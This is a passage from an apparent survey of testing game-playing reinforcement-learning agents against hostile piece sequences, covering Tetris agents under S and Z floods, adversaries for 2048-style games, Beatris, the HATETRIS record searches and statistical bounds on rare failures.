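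CBMPI's rank is less certain. Its score of 4,300 is exactly the average that Gabillon and colleagues reported for their DT-20 weights, so it appears to have been carried over from that earlier work. When Chen and colleagues replayed those weights in their own program, the average was 4,189. The DT-10 weights averaged 5,152 rows with random pieces in the same program. It is also unclear which weights produced CBMPI's scores in the seven-bag and S and Z tests. If they were the DT-10 weights, CBMPI was the best of the three under every rule, ahead of trajectory PPO.

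The scores are also weak evidence about which training method is better. The two PPO methods performed almost equally at the end of training, yet their test agents differ by 1,375 rows with random pieces. The best buffer PPO weights averaged 4,124 rows over 10,000 games, about 530 more than the buffer PPO agent in the comparison. That gap is far too large to be chance, so the comparison probably used a different set of weights. The table is best read as a test of three particular sets of weights, since another run of the same method could easily score differently.

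It is unclear why CBMPI does best on S and Z pieces. Holes are hard to avoid on that sequence, and CBMPI's weights penalize the first hole in a row heavily and further holes in the same row lightly. The DT-10 weights penalize a row with holes almost three times as much as a column transition, while buffer PPO's best weights penalize the two about equally. Concentrating the holes in a few rows leaves more rows that can be cleared, which could explain CBMPI's longer game, as could its training on boards of varied heights. Swapping individual weights between the agents would be an easy way to find out.

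Chen and colleagues also tested the frozen PPO agents on the full twenty-row board with random pieces. Over 100 games, trajectory PPO averaged 32.1 million rows and buffer PPO 13.9 million. Doubling the height multiplied their scores by roughly 6,500 and 3,900 respectively, because a taller board lets the agent survive runs of bad pieces that would end a game on the small one. Trajectory PPO also scored higher than buffer PPO with random pieces on the small board. Chen and colleagues call both agents significantly worse than CBMPI on the full board, but they replayed each set of CBMPI weights for only ten games. The DT-10 weights averaged 54 million rows in those games, with a standard deviation just as large, so trajectory PPO may not be worse than that set. Unlike the PPO agents, Gabillon and colleagues' two CBMPI weight sets change order with height, with DT-10 scoring higher on the small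 board and DT-20 on the full one.

### Why ordinary testing cannot reach the S and Z case

Clearing 34 rows of ten squares uses up 340 squares, so trajectory PPO placed at least 85 pieces before it lost. (The board can hold at most another 100 squares, so the game lasted roughly 85 to 110 pieces.) The chance that 85 independent draws alternate between S and Z, starting with either one, is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{7}\right)^{85} \approx 3 \times 10^{-72}$$

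The chance that 85 random pieces in a row are all S or Z, in any order, is (2/7)⁸⁵, or about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁷. Trajectory PPO's 10,000 test games with random pieces involved about 124 million pieces, far too few to make such a run likely, and no feasible number of extra games would change that.

Training can't reach it either. In n independent draws, the expected number of separate runs of at least k S and Z pieces is about

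$$n \times \tfrac{5}{7} \times \left(\tfrac{2}{7}\right)^k$$

This falls to about one at k = 14 for the 69 million pieces that trajectory PPO saw in training, and at k = 8 or 9 for buffer PPO's 61,440 pieces. So the longest flood either agent saw in training was probably a small fraction of the length of the one in the test.

One objection is that a sequence this rare has no bearing on how good the agent is. Suppose that surviving 85 alternating pieces at the start of a game let the agent clear 5,000 extra rows. Learning to do so would raise its average by about 10⁻⁶⁸ rows, so an agent trained to maximise its average is right not to give up even one row of ordinary performance for that skill.

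The objection is correct if only the average under the independent randomiser matters. The usual reply is that the long sequence magnifies a weakness that also appears in ordinary games. A run of ten or more S and Z pieces occurs in about one in thirty of trajectory PPO's games with random pieces, and it pushes the board some way towards the uneven, hole-ridden stacks that the long sequence produces. On this view, the S and Z test is a stress test that shows how the agent's weights rank moves on bad boards, with which it had little practice in training.

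The scores give weak support at best to the plausible idea that skill with S and Z pieces carries over to ordinary bad luck. The agent that cleared 34 rows with only S and Z pieces did better with random pieces than the one that cleared 53, and we would expect the opposite if the skill carried over. The S and Z ranking matches the seven-bag ranking, with CBMPI first and trajectory PPO last, but two unrelated rankings of three agents would agree one time in six. It is also odd that the match is with the one randomiser that forbids long runs of S and Z pieces. A more direct test would deal each agent twenty S and Z pieces, switch back to random ones, and count how often it recovers. An agent could do well on that test and still lose quickly when every piece is an S or Z.

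### The missing best score

Chen and colleagues conclude that all three agents are sensitive to harsh sequences and suggest work on robustness. The agents' scores do fall from thousands of rows to 75 or fewer, but nobody knows the best possible score for this sequence on a ten-by-ten board.

Burgiel's theorem, adapted to this board, limits a game of alternating S and Z pieces to 17,400 pieces, or 6,960 rows, which is far too high to be a useful benchmark. A person has cleared 942 rows, but on a board twice as high. A simple baseline is a player who keeps S pieces in three two-column lanes and Z pieces in the other two. The Z lanes rise faster, and by a simple count the player clears 13 rows before a Z no longer fits. All three agents easily beat this baseline, so they are doing something more useful than just separating the two pieces.

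The agents' scores give a better lower bound on the best possible score. If all three agents played the same sequence, CBMPI's game proves that 75 rows are possible, so trajectory PPO fell at least 41 rows short of the best possible score and buffer PPO at least 22. Those shortfalls are due to the agents, not the pieces. It is unknown how much of the remaining drop is also due to the agents, and CBMPI's own shortfall could be anything from zero to several thousand rows. A computer search that knows the sequence in advance could raise the lower bound considerably, since it would only have to find one long game. Agents trained on S and Z pieces would offer another comparison.

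The experiments also don't test each agent on a sequence built to defeat it. Alternating S and Z, a natural choice for someone who knows the theorem, isn't the quickest known way to end a game. Gehnen and Venier deal the same two pieces in long runs, which defeats any player on the full board within 435 pieces. An agent may also have a weakness unrelated to S and Z. So 34 rows is only an upper bound on trajectory PPO's worst-case score, and the order of the three agents could change if each were tested on its own worst sequence. Starting a search for those sequences would take little computing time, since these agents seem to play deterministically in tests and Chen and colleagues' program simulates 10,000 random moves in about a quarter of a second.

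## Experiments with adversaries that choose each piece or tile

Chen and colleagues gave agents S and Z pieces in a fixed order, regardless of how the agents played. An adaptive adversary can instead choose each piece or tile to exploit a weakness left by the last move. *Threes!, Fives, 1024!, and 2048 are Hard* (2015) mentions Evil2048, a variant that uses a heuristic to guess the worst square and value for each new tile. An adversary can make better-informed choices by using a learned player's estimates of how good each board is.

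### Turning a value table against the player

Guei's players keep these estimates in an n-tuple network. An n-tuple is a fixed group of n squares, such as one row of the board. Each group has a table with one number for every combination of tiles its squares can hold, and the value of a board is the sum of the matching entries:

$$V(s') = \sum_i T_i[\text{tiles of } s' \text{ on group } i]$$

The simplest layout, which Guei calls Lines, uses the four rows and four columns, so valuing a board takes eight lookups. Larger groups of squares capture more of the board but need far more memory. If each square is empty or holds one of 14 kinds of tile, a table for six squares has 15⁶ entries, about 11 million. With 22 kinds of tile, it has 148 million.

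Now suppose the adversary is about to place a tile. The table holds values for afterstates, but once the adversary has placed a tile, the board is waiting for a slide. The adversary therefore has to look one step further. For each tile it could place, it tries every slide the player could answer with, adds the points earned to the value of the resulting afterstate, and keeps the highest total. It then places the tile for which that highest total is lowest:

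$$e^* = \arg\min_e \, \max_a \,[\, r(s'+e,a) + V(f(s'+e,a)) \,]$$

This example uses a 2048 board with only two rows and two columns. After the player's slide, the top row holds an 8 and a 2, and the bottom row is empty. The adversary can place a 2 or a 4 under either tile. The values in this table are invented, but everything else follows from the rules.

| New tile | Player's best slide | Points plus afterstate value | Can the following tile end the game? |
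|---|---|---|---|
| 2 under the 8 | Right | 0 + 60 = 60 | No |
| 4 under the 8 | Down | 0 + 52 = 52 | Yes |
| 2 under the 2 | Up | 4 + 64 = 68 | No |
| 4 under the 2 | Left | 0 + 50 = 50 | No |

An adversary that stops here places a 4 under the 2, the lowest total. If it looks one tile further, it places a 4 under the 8 instead, and the player is lost. Only two slides are then legal. After a slide to the right, a 2 in the last empty square leaves no equal neighbours, and after a slide down, a 4 does the same. The value of 52 isn't a mistake, though. Under the ordinary randomiser the player would slide down, and the fatal 4 would come only one time in ten. (With correct averages the 4 under the 8 would in fact score slightly lower than the 4 under the 2, but a learned table can easily put two such close values in the wrong order.)

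Placing the 4 under the 2 leaves the player a safe reply. If the player slides left, the last empty square has a 2 on one side and a 4 on the other, so either new tile can merge. If the player slides down, a new 4 ends the game. A player whose table wrongly favoured sliding down would therefore lose through its own mistake, whereas no player can survive if the adversary places a 4 under the 8 and then chooses the next tile correctly. Scores alone would not distinguish the avoidable loss from the unavoidable one.

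The example also shows why the extra step matters. Sliding left after the second placement gives the same layout as the first placement, with 8 and 2 above a 4 and an empty square. The player is safe in this layout if a tile comes next but loses if they have to slide. An adversary that looked up the layout directly would get 50 for a position it had already won.

On a full-size 2048 board with eight empty squares, the adversary can place a tile in 16 ways, and the player has up to four replies to each. One round of search takes up to 64 evaluations, and two rounds take about 4,000. Alpha-beta pruning skips branches that cannot change the decision. Suppose the adversary has already found that placing a 4 under the 8 holds the player to zero points. If it then finds that placing a 2 under the 2 lets the player earn 4 points by sliding up, it can reject that placement without checking the player's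 other replies.

A minimax adversary is built on the assumption that the player will find the best reply, so it never tries to induce a mistake. An adversary with a copy of the player's program could run it to predict the next slide, which would also leave fewer branches to search. This would test brittleness more directly, because the adversary would search for losses that this particular player could have avoided.

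An adversary that uses the player's table to judge boards is least reliable on those where the player has had the least practice. Training changes only the entries that match boards the player meets, so a combination that never came up keeps its starting value. If that value is zero, unfamiliar boards look bad and the adversary steers towards them, whether or not they are dangerous. With the high starting values that Guei used for his strongest players, it would steer away from them.

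### The adversaries from Guei's course

In 2017 and 2018, Guei and his colleagues asked graduate students in a course to build such adversaries for two games related to 2048. In one of them, 2584, the tiles have Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...), and two tiles merge if their numbers are adjacent in the series. New tiles are normally 1s and 2s, but the course used 1s with probability 0.75 and 3s with probability 0.25. This is harder because a 3 merges with neither a 1 nor another 3. Each new tile's type was still random, but the adversary chose its square.

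In Threes!, each slide moves a tile by at most one square. A 1 merges with a 2 to make a 3, and tiles of 3 or higher merge with tiles of equal value. The ordinary game deals small tiles from a shuffled bag of twelve, occasionally adds a larger one, and gives the player a hint about the next tile before each slide. The course let the adversary choose each new tile's type and the square where it appeared.

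The students' adversaries faced five standard players. Players 1 and 2 shared a Lines network, and players 3, 4 and 5 shared a network built on six-square groups. Players 1 and 3 used only their tables, while players 2 and 4 added a short expectimax search. Player 5 used a search suited to a hostile opponent. In Threes! this was minimax, and in 2584 it was a mixture that averages over the tile's type and assumes the tile lands on the worst square. Guei chose expectimax for players 2 and 4 because its assumption of random placement made them easier to beat.

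A player won a game of 2584 by making a 2584 tile, and a game of Threes! by making a 384 tile. Each student's grade was the percentage of games that the standard players lost.

| | 2584 (2017) | Threes! (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversaries submitted | 31 | 37 |
| Games the standard players lost | 87.5% ± 14.7% | 52.7% ± 35.6% |
| Adversaries that made them lose at least 90% | 18 | 9 |
| Adversaries that made them lose under 80% | 4 | 26 |
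| Adversaries that used extra search | 29 | 25 |
| Games the students' own players lost to random tiles | 18.0% | 11.2% |

Guei gives no win rates for the five standard players under random placement, but other figures from the course allow a rough estimate for 2584. With the harder mix of 1s and 3s, a Lines player won about 40% of games against random placement, and about 70% with a short expectimax search. Players 1 and 2 would therefore have lost roughly 60% and 30% of their games even without an adversary. If the other three lost 18% of theirs, like the students' own players, the five together would have lost about 29%. On that estimate, hostile placement roughly tripled the loss rate.

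The results for Threes! vary enormously between students, so its lower figure may not mean that its players coped better with hostile tiles. The better half of the Threes! adversaries beat the standard players in 84.3% of games on average, which means the other half won only about 21%. All the adversaries faced the same five players. Someone who had tested those players against one of the weaker adversaries would have seen a loss rate not far above the 11% that the students' own players had with random tiles, and might have called the standard players robust.

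Any one adversary gives only an upper bound on the players' worst-case score, so the result against the strongest adversary, not the average over a class of students, is the most useful figure for judging the players. Eighteen adversaries in 2584 and nine in Threes! made the standard players lose at least 90% of their games. In both games, then, the players win at most about 10% of games on average against the best adversary.

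Guei had expected Threes! to be the easier game to attack, since a plain minimax search is simpler to write than one that also averages over tile types. He suggests that students mishandled the hints, made mistakes when they reused their networks, or wrote faulty minimax searches. Twelve of the 37 Threes! adversaries used no extra search at all. The rules may also have helped the players, because a new tile in Threes! enters on the side opposite the last slide. This gives the adversary at most four squares to choose from, while in 2584 it can use any empty square.

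Most students also reused a table they had trained for their own player under random tiles. The values in such a table are based on ordinary luck, like the 52 in the small example. Guei recommended retraining the table for hostile play, but only a few students did, and he expected the mismatch to weaken play only a little. Deeper search would have corrected some of these errors, but programs had to make ten moves a second, which left too little time for it even with alpha-beta pruning.

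Guei reports the loss rates only as averages over the five players. Separate figures would have been useful, especially for players 4 and 5, which share a table and differ only in what their searches assume about chance. If player 5 survived much more often, then many of player 4's losses were avoidable.

Each year ended with a tournament in which students' players faced other students' adversaries. Each match had two games, with the students swapping roles, and the student whose player scored more won. The winner of the 2584 tournament had not done especially well in the earlier projects, while some students who had done well finished near the bottom. Strength under random tiles may therefore be a poor predictor of strength under hostile ones. But match results also depended on each student's own adversary, and many programs changed between projects, so the tournament can't isolate the effect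 of hostile tiles.

### Boards small enough to solve

One of the earlier projects required students to solve these games exactly on a board of two rows and three columns. Their programs searched every possible game and stored the value of each position, which normally took less than a second. For Threes! they computed the best possible average under ordinary tiles, the points a perfect player can secure with the worst tiles the rules allow, and the points available with the best tiles. In these examples from the dissertation, a slash separates the two rows and a dash marks an empty square.

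| Position | Next tile | Average | Worst tiles | Best tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – 1 – / – – 2, player to slide | 3 | 456 | 258 | 1,092 |
| 1 12 3 / 1 2 6, player to slide | 2 | 327 | 81 | 1,053 |
| – – 3 / 3 6 12, tile to come | 1 | 310 | 0 | 1,050 |

The larger experiments lack these baselines for perfect play. From the first position, the best possible average is 456 and the best guaranteed score is 258, so even perfect play scores 198 points less when an adversary chooses the tiles. If a learned agent averaged 440 from there but scored only 150 against an adversary, its score would have fallen by 290 points, and the 92 points beyond the unavoidable 198 would count as brittleness. From the third position, no player can guarantee another point, so a score of zero against an adversary is not evidence of a weakness in the agent.

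The standard 2048 board is much too large for this method. Its 16 squares, each with 15 possible contents, allow about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ layouts, compared with at most 11 million for six squares. *2048 is (PSPACE) Hard, but Sometimes Easy* (2014) also treats 2048 as a game against an adversary, but its adversary can place several tiles at once and use any power of two. A limit proved for that game may not hold when the adversary can place only one tile at a time, a 2 or a 4.

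Nobody seems to have trained an agent on the small board and tested it against the exact solution, although this would take little compute. The same solver could also measure the strength of adversaries. For example, if a student's table-based adversary held a perfect player to 300 points from the first position, it would be 42 points weaker than a perfect adversary.

### Adversarial Tetris

The third Reinforcement Learning Competition, in 2009, included an event called Adversarial Tetris, in which an unknown adversary picked the falling pieces to make the game harder. The organisers tested agents on boards of several sizes and against several adversaries, so an agent tuned to one board or one way of choosing pieces would have been at a disadvantage. According to *The Reinforcement Learning Competitions* (2010), they had redesigned their evaluation framework in 2008 to encourage robust learning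 methods and kept it for 2009.

Rovatsou and Lagoudakis (2010), in *Minimax search and reinforcement learning for adversarial tetris*, combined a minimax search, with alpha-beta pruning, and a value function that the agent learned over a small set of board features. They used a variation of least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD). The ordinary form of this method writes the value of a board as φ(s) · w, where φ(s) lists the features and w their weights. It then solves for the weights at which the usual step-by-step corrections balance out over all the recorded moves:

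$$\sum_t \phi(s_t)\,[\, r_{t+1} + \gamma\, \phi(s_{t+1}) \cdot w - \phi(s_t) \cdot w \,] = 0$$

Here γ is a discount on later points. With k features, this is a system of k equations in k unknowns, so a small feature set makes it quick to solve and usually means the agent needs fewer games. This helps when the adversary is new and the agent has to learn about it by playing.

The learned values reflect the pieces that the adversary dealt in training, while the search always uses the worst possible piece. The search would therefore be too cautious against an adversary that did not always deal the worst piece, and the values would be too high against one stronger than the adversary in training.

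Rovatsou and Lagoudakis's abstract reports good performance over a wide range of boards and adversaries but gives no figures. Such results are hard to interpret without knowing how strong the adversaries were. On the standard board, a player facing freely chosen pieces has a proven guarantee of clearing only one row. If an agent clears many rows, either the adversary chose some pieces badly or the true guarantee is much higher, and it's impossible to tell which from the score alone.

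### Beatris and the helpful adversary

Beatris replaces the search with a second learning program. Agnihotri, Costis and colleagues built it to improve on HATETRIS, a Tetris variant with a hand-written rule for dealing bad pieces. Their informal write-up gives little detail about how they tested Beatris.

Their player uses a neural network and four features: rows cleared, holes, total height and bumpiness (the sum of the height differences between neighbouring columns). They trained it with Q-learning, which learns how much reward to expect from each choice. At first its average score was only 16, which they equate with four rows. A heavier penalty for losing helped considerably, and the average reached 135 after they also penalised the largest height difference between any two columns.

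Beatris learns in much the same way but with the opposite aims. It loses a point for every round the player survives, loses more when rows clear, and gains points when the surface becomes uneven. It earns the largest reward for ending the game.

| Pieces dealt by | Average score of the final player | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary game | 135 | about 316,000 |
| First version of Beatris | 50 | not given |
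| Second version of Beatris | 18 | 45 |

Training of the first version kept getting stuck. When the team watched the games, they found Beatris dealing the same piece over and over while the player cleared the same rows. This could continue forever because, as Brzustowski showed, a player can survive an endless run of any single piece type. The team blamed Beatris's greedy play, which gave too much weight to immediate gains. The discount factor may also have contributed. The player's training used a factor between 0.8 and 0.9, and if Beatris used the same range, losing one point per round forever would reduce its total discounted reward by only 5 to 10 points.

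The team then rewarded Beatris for creating holes, and the player's average fell from 50 to 18. If they had tested only with the first version, a flaw in the adversary would have made their estimate of the player's worst case almost three times too high. That first version lowered the average of an earlier, weaker player only from 16 to 13, compared with a fall from 135 to 50 for the improved player. The weaker player clears only four rows in an ordinary game, so its average had little room to fall, and the small drop is not evidence of robustness.

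The average of 135 for ordinary games is also somewhat suspect. If a single game scored 316,000, the sample would need at least 2,300 games to average 135, even if all the others scored nothing. Either the team played thousands of test games and a few very long ones dominate the average, or the average and the maximum come from different sets of games. The highest scores are consistent with the averages, since some ordinary games went on for a very long time and none did against the second version of Beatris.

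Beatris may not have found the worst pieces for this player either, because it learned through trial and error and had already once learned a habit that helped its opponent. The team wished they had also tested their player against HATETRIS, which would have shown whether a simple fixed rule could lower the score further.

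## HATETRIS: learned search against one hostile rule

HATETRIS is a browser game that the programmer Sam Hughes, known online as qntm, published in 2010. It chooses each piece by a short written rule, with no learning or randomness. Hobbyists have since raised the best score against this rule from 5 rows to 366, and the later records came from programs that search huge numbers of boards.

An earlier malicious Tetris, *Bastet* (short for "bastard Tetris"), appeared on the news site Slashdot in April 2005, and a 2009 rewrite added a harder mode without a preview of the next piece. According to the Tetris Wiki, Bastet does not always deal the worst piece, and a skilful player can manipulate it into dealing useful ones. Bastet is "far too forgiving", according to the description of *HATETRIS* on bee.games.

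### The rule on one board

For each of the seven pieces, HATETRIS tries every place where the player could put it and finds the lowest stack that could result, measured to the highest filled square after any full rows disappear. It then deals the piece for which this lowest height is greatest:

$$e^* = \arg\max_e \, \min_a \, \text{height}(f(s'+e,a))$$

Ties go to S first, then Z. The formula has the same form as the one for adversaries built from a player's value table, but uses height instead of the learned values.

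Suppose the nine left-hand columns are each filled four squares high and the tenth is empty.

| Piece | Rows cleared by the lowest placement | Height afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| I | 4 | 0 |
| L | 2 | 3 |
| J | 1 | 4 |
| S | 1 | 5 |
| T | 1 | 5 |
| Z | 0 | 6 |
| O | 0 | 6 |

Z and O tie at six, so the player gets a Z. The I piece would clear the whole board, so the rule would choose it last. On an empty board, every piece except the I leaves a height of two, and the tie-break makes the first piece an S.

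The rule looks only one piece ahead and ignores holes, which the player can exploit. If a tower 14 rows high stands against one wall and the rest of the board is low, any piece that lands below the top of the tower and clears nothing leaves the height at 14. When none of the seven pieces can clear a row, they all tie and the player gets an S. When each of the seven can clear exactly one row, they tie at 13, and the player gets an S and clears the row. Building high therefore makes the pieces more predictable, and the best games have high stacks. In a 247-piece record game from 2022, the stack first reached the top at piece 120.

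### From 5 rows to 366

The same placements always bring the same pieces, so players could post a replay and others could improve on it. The score is the number of rows cleared. Most of the history below comes from Hall of Dreams' *Losing the World Record in HATETRIS*, a post by David Freiberg and Felipe, two friends who held the record twice before losing it. CoRecursive's *HATETRIS*, a podcast interview with them, also covers how they won it back.

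| When | Player | Record | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, first days | Hughes, then commenters | 5, 7 | By hand |
| 2010, within about a month | Several, ending with Deasuke | 11 to 30 | By hand, from shared replays |
| 2017 | chromeyhex | 31 | Improved the 30-row game |
| Summer 2021 | knewjade | 32 to 66 | Better endings, then computer search |
| 29 May 2022 | David and Felipe | 86 | Search keeping 25 million boards |
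| Early November 2022 | David and Felipe | 148 | Search with lookahead, 1 million boards |
| November 2022 | Tim, a Dutch programmer | 157, 170, 232 | Same lookahead, better scoring of boards |
| By 26 November 2022 | knewjade | 289 | Neural network, about 250,000 boards |
| Later | David and Felipe | 366 | Based on knewjade's network |

According to Knewjade's notes on GitHub, the 86-row record dates from 29 May 2022, and he had reached 289 rows by 26 November. A public version of Knewjade's method produced an intermediate score of 302, thecog19 reports in *HATETRIS public beamsearch*. The 366-row game is the latest record in these accounts, and nobody has shown that it is the maximum.

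Past estimates of the maximum HATETRIS score have been too low. David and Felipe first thought the limit was about 30 rows. They later searched every possible game on low ten-column boards and found that the best player clears 1, 4, 8 and 12 rows at heights of four, five, six and seven (figures they corrected in 2024). Extrapolating from the lengths of these games to the full height of 16 rows, they predicted a best score of 102 or 103. Their own program beat that prediction within months. A record that stands for years is therefore weak evidence that no better score exists, and exact solutions for small boards can be badly misleading about a larger one.

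### Planning a whole game

A list of placements worked out in advance can score as well as any policy against a rule without randomness. Such a list is useless in ordinary Tetris, because ten random pieces can arrive in 7¹⁰ (about 282 million) sequences. In HATETRIS, the player's placements determine which pieces follow, so a program with an exact copy of the rule can plan hundreds of pieces ahead.

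David and Felipe estimate that playing out every game would still take about 30 million years at a billion moves a second. The record programs instead use beam search. From each board it has kept, the program tries every placement of the piece that HATETRIS would deal, which gives about 15 new boards on average. It scores all the new boards, keeps the best N, a fixed number called the beam width, and discards the rest. When every remaining game has ended, it traces the best one back to the start.

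A programmer called threepipes tried this in a 2019 class project and reached 15 to 18 rows. Knewjade found his slides two years later and devised a much better way to score boards. It penalized holes and a high surface, and added a bonus for each kind of piece that could clear a row. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates, set the weights. With these weights and 25 million boards, Knewjade cleared 66 rows. David and Felipe got only 53 with the same weights in their own program and never found out why, so small details of the code evidently matter.

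A faster copy of the game lets the search use a wider beam or do more work on each board. David and Felipe's final program takes about 5 microseconds per move, almost 100,000 times faster per core than their first. It stores all the positions a falling piece could occupy at one height as bits in a single 64-bit number, with four bits for each column, one per rotation. Shifting the number by four bits moves all these positions one column sideways at once. Another operation then removes every position that overlaps a filled square.

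They spent some of that speed on lookahead. A test on a board 100 rows high had produced a game that stacked pieces almost to the ceiling and then cleared 25 rows with 25 pieces. The old scoring undervalued such long preparations, so the new version checked whether an S could clear a row, whether another S could clear the next, and so on. Let W_k be the board after k of these clears, h its score for shape, n the rows already cleared and λ the value of a row. The new score is then roughly

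$$H(W_0) = \max_{k \ge 0} \, [\, h(W_k) + \lambda\,(n + k/2) \,]$$

Rows that the player could clear soon count half as much as rows already cleared, which stops the program from putting off clears for ever. (Where an S would clear two rows, HATETRIS never deals it, so the program checks Z pieces instead.)

At widths up to 10,000, this lookahead added at most four rows. At 100,000 it raised the score from 24 to 62, and at a million the program cleared 148 rows, so a comparison using only narrow searches would have missed almost all of the benefit. (CoRecursive gives 82 for the run at 100,000, but 62 fits Hall of Dreams' description of that score as twice the 2017 record of 31.)

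### Networks that failed and one that worked

David and Felipe had started with machine learning in 2021. They copied the general design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, in which a neural network guides a tree search and then learns from the resulting games. Their scores rose to 22 rows and then stopped improving. As a last attempt, they used knewjade's way of scoring boards to generate 10,000 games, the best of which cleared 20 rows. They trained a network on these games for two weeks, but it cleared at most 17 rows.

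The failure is weak evidence about whether a network can learn HATETRIS. The team had only tens of thousands of games to train on, and producing a million training positions took more than two weeks. They also admit leaving out parts of AlphaZero that they did not understand. By their estimate, a proper attempt needed a thousand of Google's specialised chips for a month. They won a grant for the chips but could not afford the ordinary computers needed to run them.

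Knewjade's network needed far less computation. He used NNUE, a network design that Yu Nasu published in 2018 for shogi. It has one very wide layer followed by only a few others, and most of its inputs are zero for any board. The program can skip the calculations for the zero inputs, so if only 1% are non-zero, the first layer runs about 100 times faster. An ordinary processor could evaluate a shogi position in under a microsecond.

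He also changed what the network had to predict. David and Felipe's network tried to forecast the final score of a game, which may depend on hundreds of later moves. Knewjade's only had to judge how good a position the player could reach in ten more moves. He took 8,000 boards at random from a wide beam search and played on for ten moves from each. The target for a board W was then

$$y(W) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if every line of play ends within ten moves} \\ \max_{W'} V_{\text{old}}(W') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

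where W′ runs over the boards reached after ten moves and V_old is the previous way of ranking them. A new network learned these targets, and its rankings then supplied the targets for the next. Each network thus learned to judge at a glance what the one before it needed ten moves of search to see. The scale ran from +1 at the start of a game to −1 at the end, and the number of rows cleared played no part in it.

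In knewjade's HATETRIS search, the network ranks boards, the beam search keeps the highest-ranked ones, and the game's exact rule determines every piece. Knewjade cleared 289 rows this way, 16 hours after Tim cleared 232, using a beam a tenth as wide as Tim's. That is good evidence that the network ranked boards better than Tim's hand-built formula, although each method's record is a single game. Knewjade also used David and Felipe's lookahead, so the improvement over his earlier 66 rows can't be attributed entirely to the network.

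### Has anyone shown unending play?

In the original version of the rule, the next piece depended only on the board, so a player who returned to an earlier board could repeat the same placements, receive the same pieces and continue forever. To prevent this, Hughes changed the game in 2021 to count how often each board has occurred. It now narrows the choice to the pieces that allow the least repetition before comparing heights.

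knewjade's 289-row game triggered the safeguard, which nobody had previously shown to be necessary on the full-sized board. Tim found another loop the next day, and David and Felipe later found more. qntm's *hatetris* offers a version without the safeguard, HATETRIS Mild, and confirms that a player can clear rows forever in it.

No one has proved that play can continue forever in the standard game. The board has only finitely many arrangements, so an endless game would have to repeat some of them. Under the current rule, the player can return to an earlier board only if each of the seven pieces would allow a return to some earlier board. Hall of Dreams lists whether this can ever happen as an open question.

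The safeguard also complicates the search, because the next piece can now depend on the entire game. A program that stores only the current board may therefore predict the wrong piece. Checking the history of every board would have made the fast programs much slower, and Tim stopped competing rather than rebuild his program.

### What a high score proves

A record game of HATETRIS proves that a player can clear 366 rows against this rule, since anyone can replay it in the original program. If a learned agent clears only 20, better play could have cleared at least 346 more under the same rule.

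The same game proves very little about play against other hostile pieces. Some adversaries are harsher than HATETRIS in a long game. Gehnen and Venier's list of 435 pieces, which is fixed regardless of the board, ends any game before the player can clear more than 174 rows, fewer than half of the current record. Burgiel's alternating S and Z pieces also end every game eventually, which HATETRIS Mild cannot guarantee.

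The programs also depend on HATETRIS in ways that could make them play worse under other rules. The record itself is a list of placements, and one unexpected piece could make the rest of the list useless. The scoring of boards might transfer better, since holes are bad under almost any rule, but the lookahead relies on the steady supply of S pieces that HATETRIS provides. An independent randomiser deals three S pieces in a row with a probability of only one in 343. Knewjade's network has a similar bias, because every ten-move continuation in its training used the pieces that HATETRIS would deal. Its values therefore apply to play against HATETRIS, much as ordinary agents' values apply to play with ordinary random pieces.

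No published test seems to show how the network performs against another adversary or with ordinary random pieces. Such a test would be fairly easy to set up, because Hughes's program already includes Brzustowski's and Burgiel's rules and accepts new ones. New rules must be deterministic, so random pieces would have to come from a list drawn beforehand. For a fair comparison with agents such as CBMPI, the network would also have to choose each placement without using the rule to search ahead. Otherwise the test would again measure planning against known pieces.

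David and Felipe have proposed another opponent, NNUEvil, which would use a network like knewjade's to deal the piece whose best placement leaves the worst board. It would also check whether the player could clear several rows in succession, the weakness that their lookahead exploits. They strongly suspect it would be much harder than HATETRIS, but they have not built it. Even half a second of calculation per piece would make a search through millions of boards impractically slow.

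## Automated search for rare failures

The HATETRIS programs kept the piece rule fixed and searched for good placements. A tester can instead keep the player fixed and search for the chance events it handles worst. This search is most useful when failures are so rare that ordinary test games would probably miss them.

### What a run of clean games proves

Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of its games. The tester has to define failure in advance, for example as a crash, or as a Tetris game that ends before 100 rows. The chance that n independent games contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

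$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For n = 1,000 the exact bound is 0.299%, or about one game in 334. An agent that fails on average once in 1,000 games has a 37% chance of completing a 1,000-game test without failing, and one that fails on average once in 10,000 has a 90% chance.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a self-driving car for which one crash outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the 3/n bound, its maker would need about 300 million clean miles to be 95% confident that the car is worth using. (Their appendix puts the chance of seeing no failure in 2/p games above 50%, but the limit it relies on gives e⁻², about 14%.)

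The bound assumes independent games. Chen and colleagues' 10,000 S and Z games per agent were apparently one game repeated, so they count as one, and even with no failures the bound would be 95%, which is too high to be useful. The bound also applies only to the randomiser used in the test.

### Low percentiles and the worst 5% of games

Tail measures describe an agent's bad games separately from its average. The 5th percentile is the score that the worst 5% of games do not exceed. The mean of the worst 5% averages the scores in that group. If q_u is the score at percentile 100u, it equals

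$$\frac{1}{0.05}\int_0^{0.05} q_u \, du$$

In finance, the corresponding measures are value at risk and conditional value at risk. They can disagree sharply, as two invented agents show.

| Agent | Scores in 100 games | Average | 5th percentile | Mean of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 games at 100, 4 games at 0 | 96 | 100 | 20 |
| B | 100 games at 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

Agent A has the better average and the better 5th percentile, because its fifth-lowest score is 100. Its occasional scores of zero appear only in the last column.

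For the Tetris agents, tail measures might add very little to the mean. If the risk of losing stays constant throughout a game, the 5th percentile is about 5.1% of the mean, and the average of the worst 5% of games is about 2.5% of it. For Trajectory PPO, which has a mean of 4,965 rows, these would be about 255 and 126 rows. The percentages would be the same for every agent with constant risk, so the mean and both tail measures would rank such agents identically.

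Tail measures also lose sensitivity when failures are very rare. If an agent normally scores 100 but scores zero once in 100,000 games, its mean score over the worst 5% of games is 99.98, and the tester still has to find the one game it failed.

### Learning from weaker agents where to look

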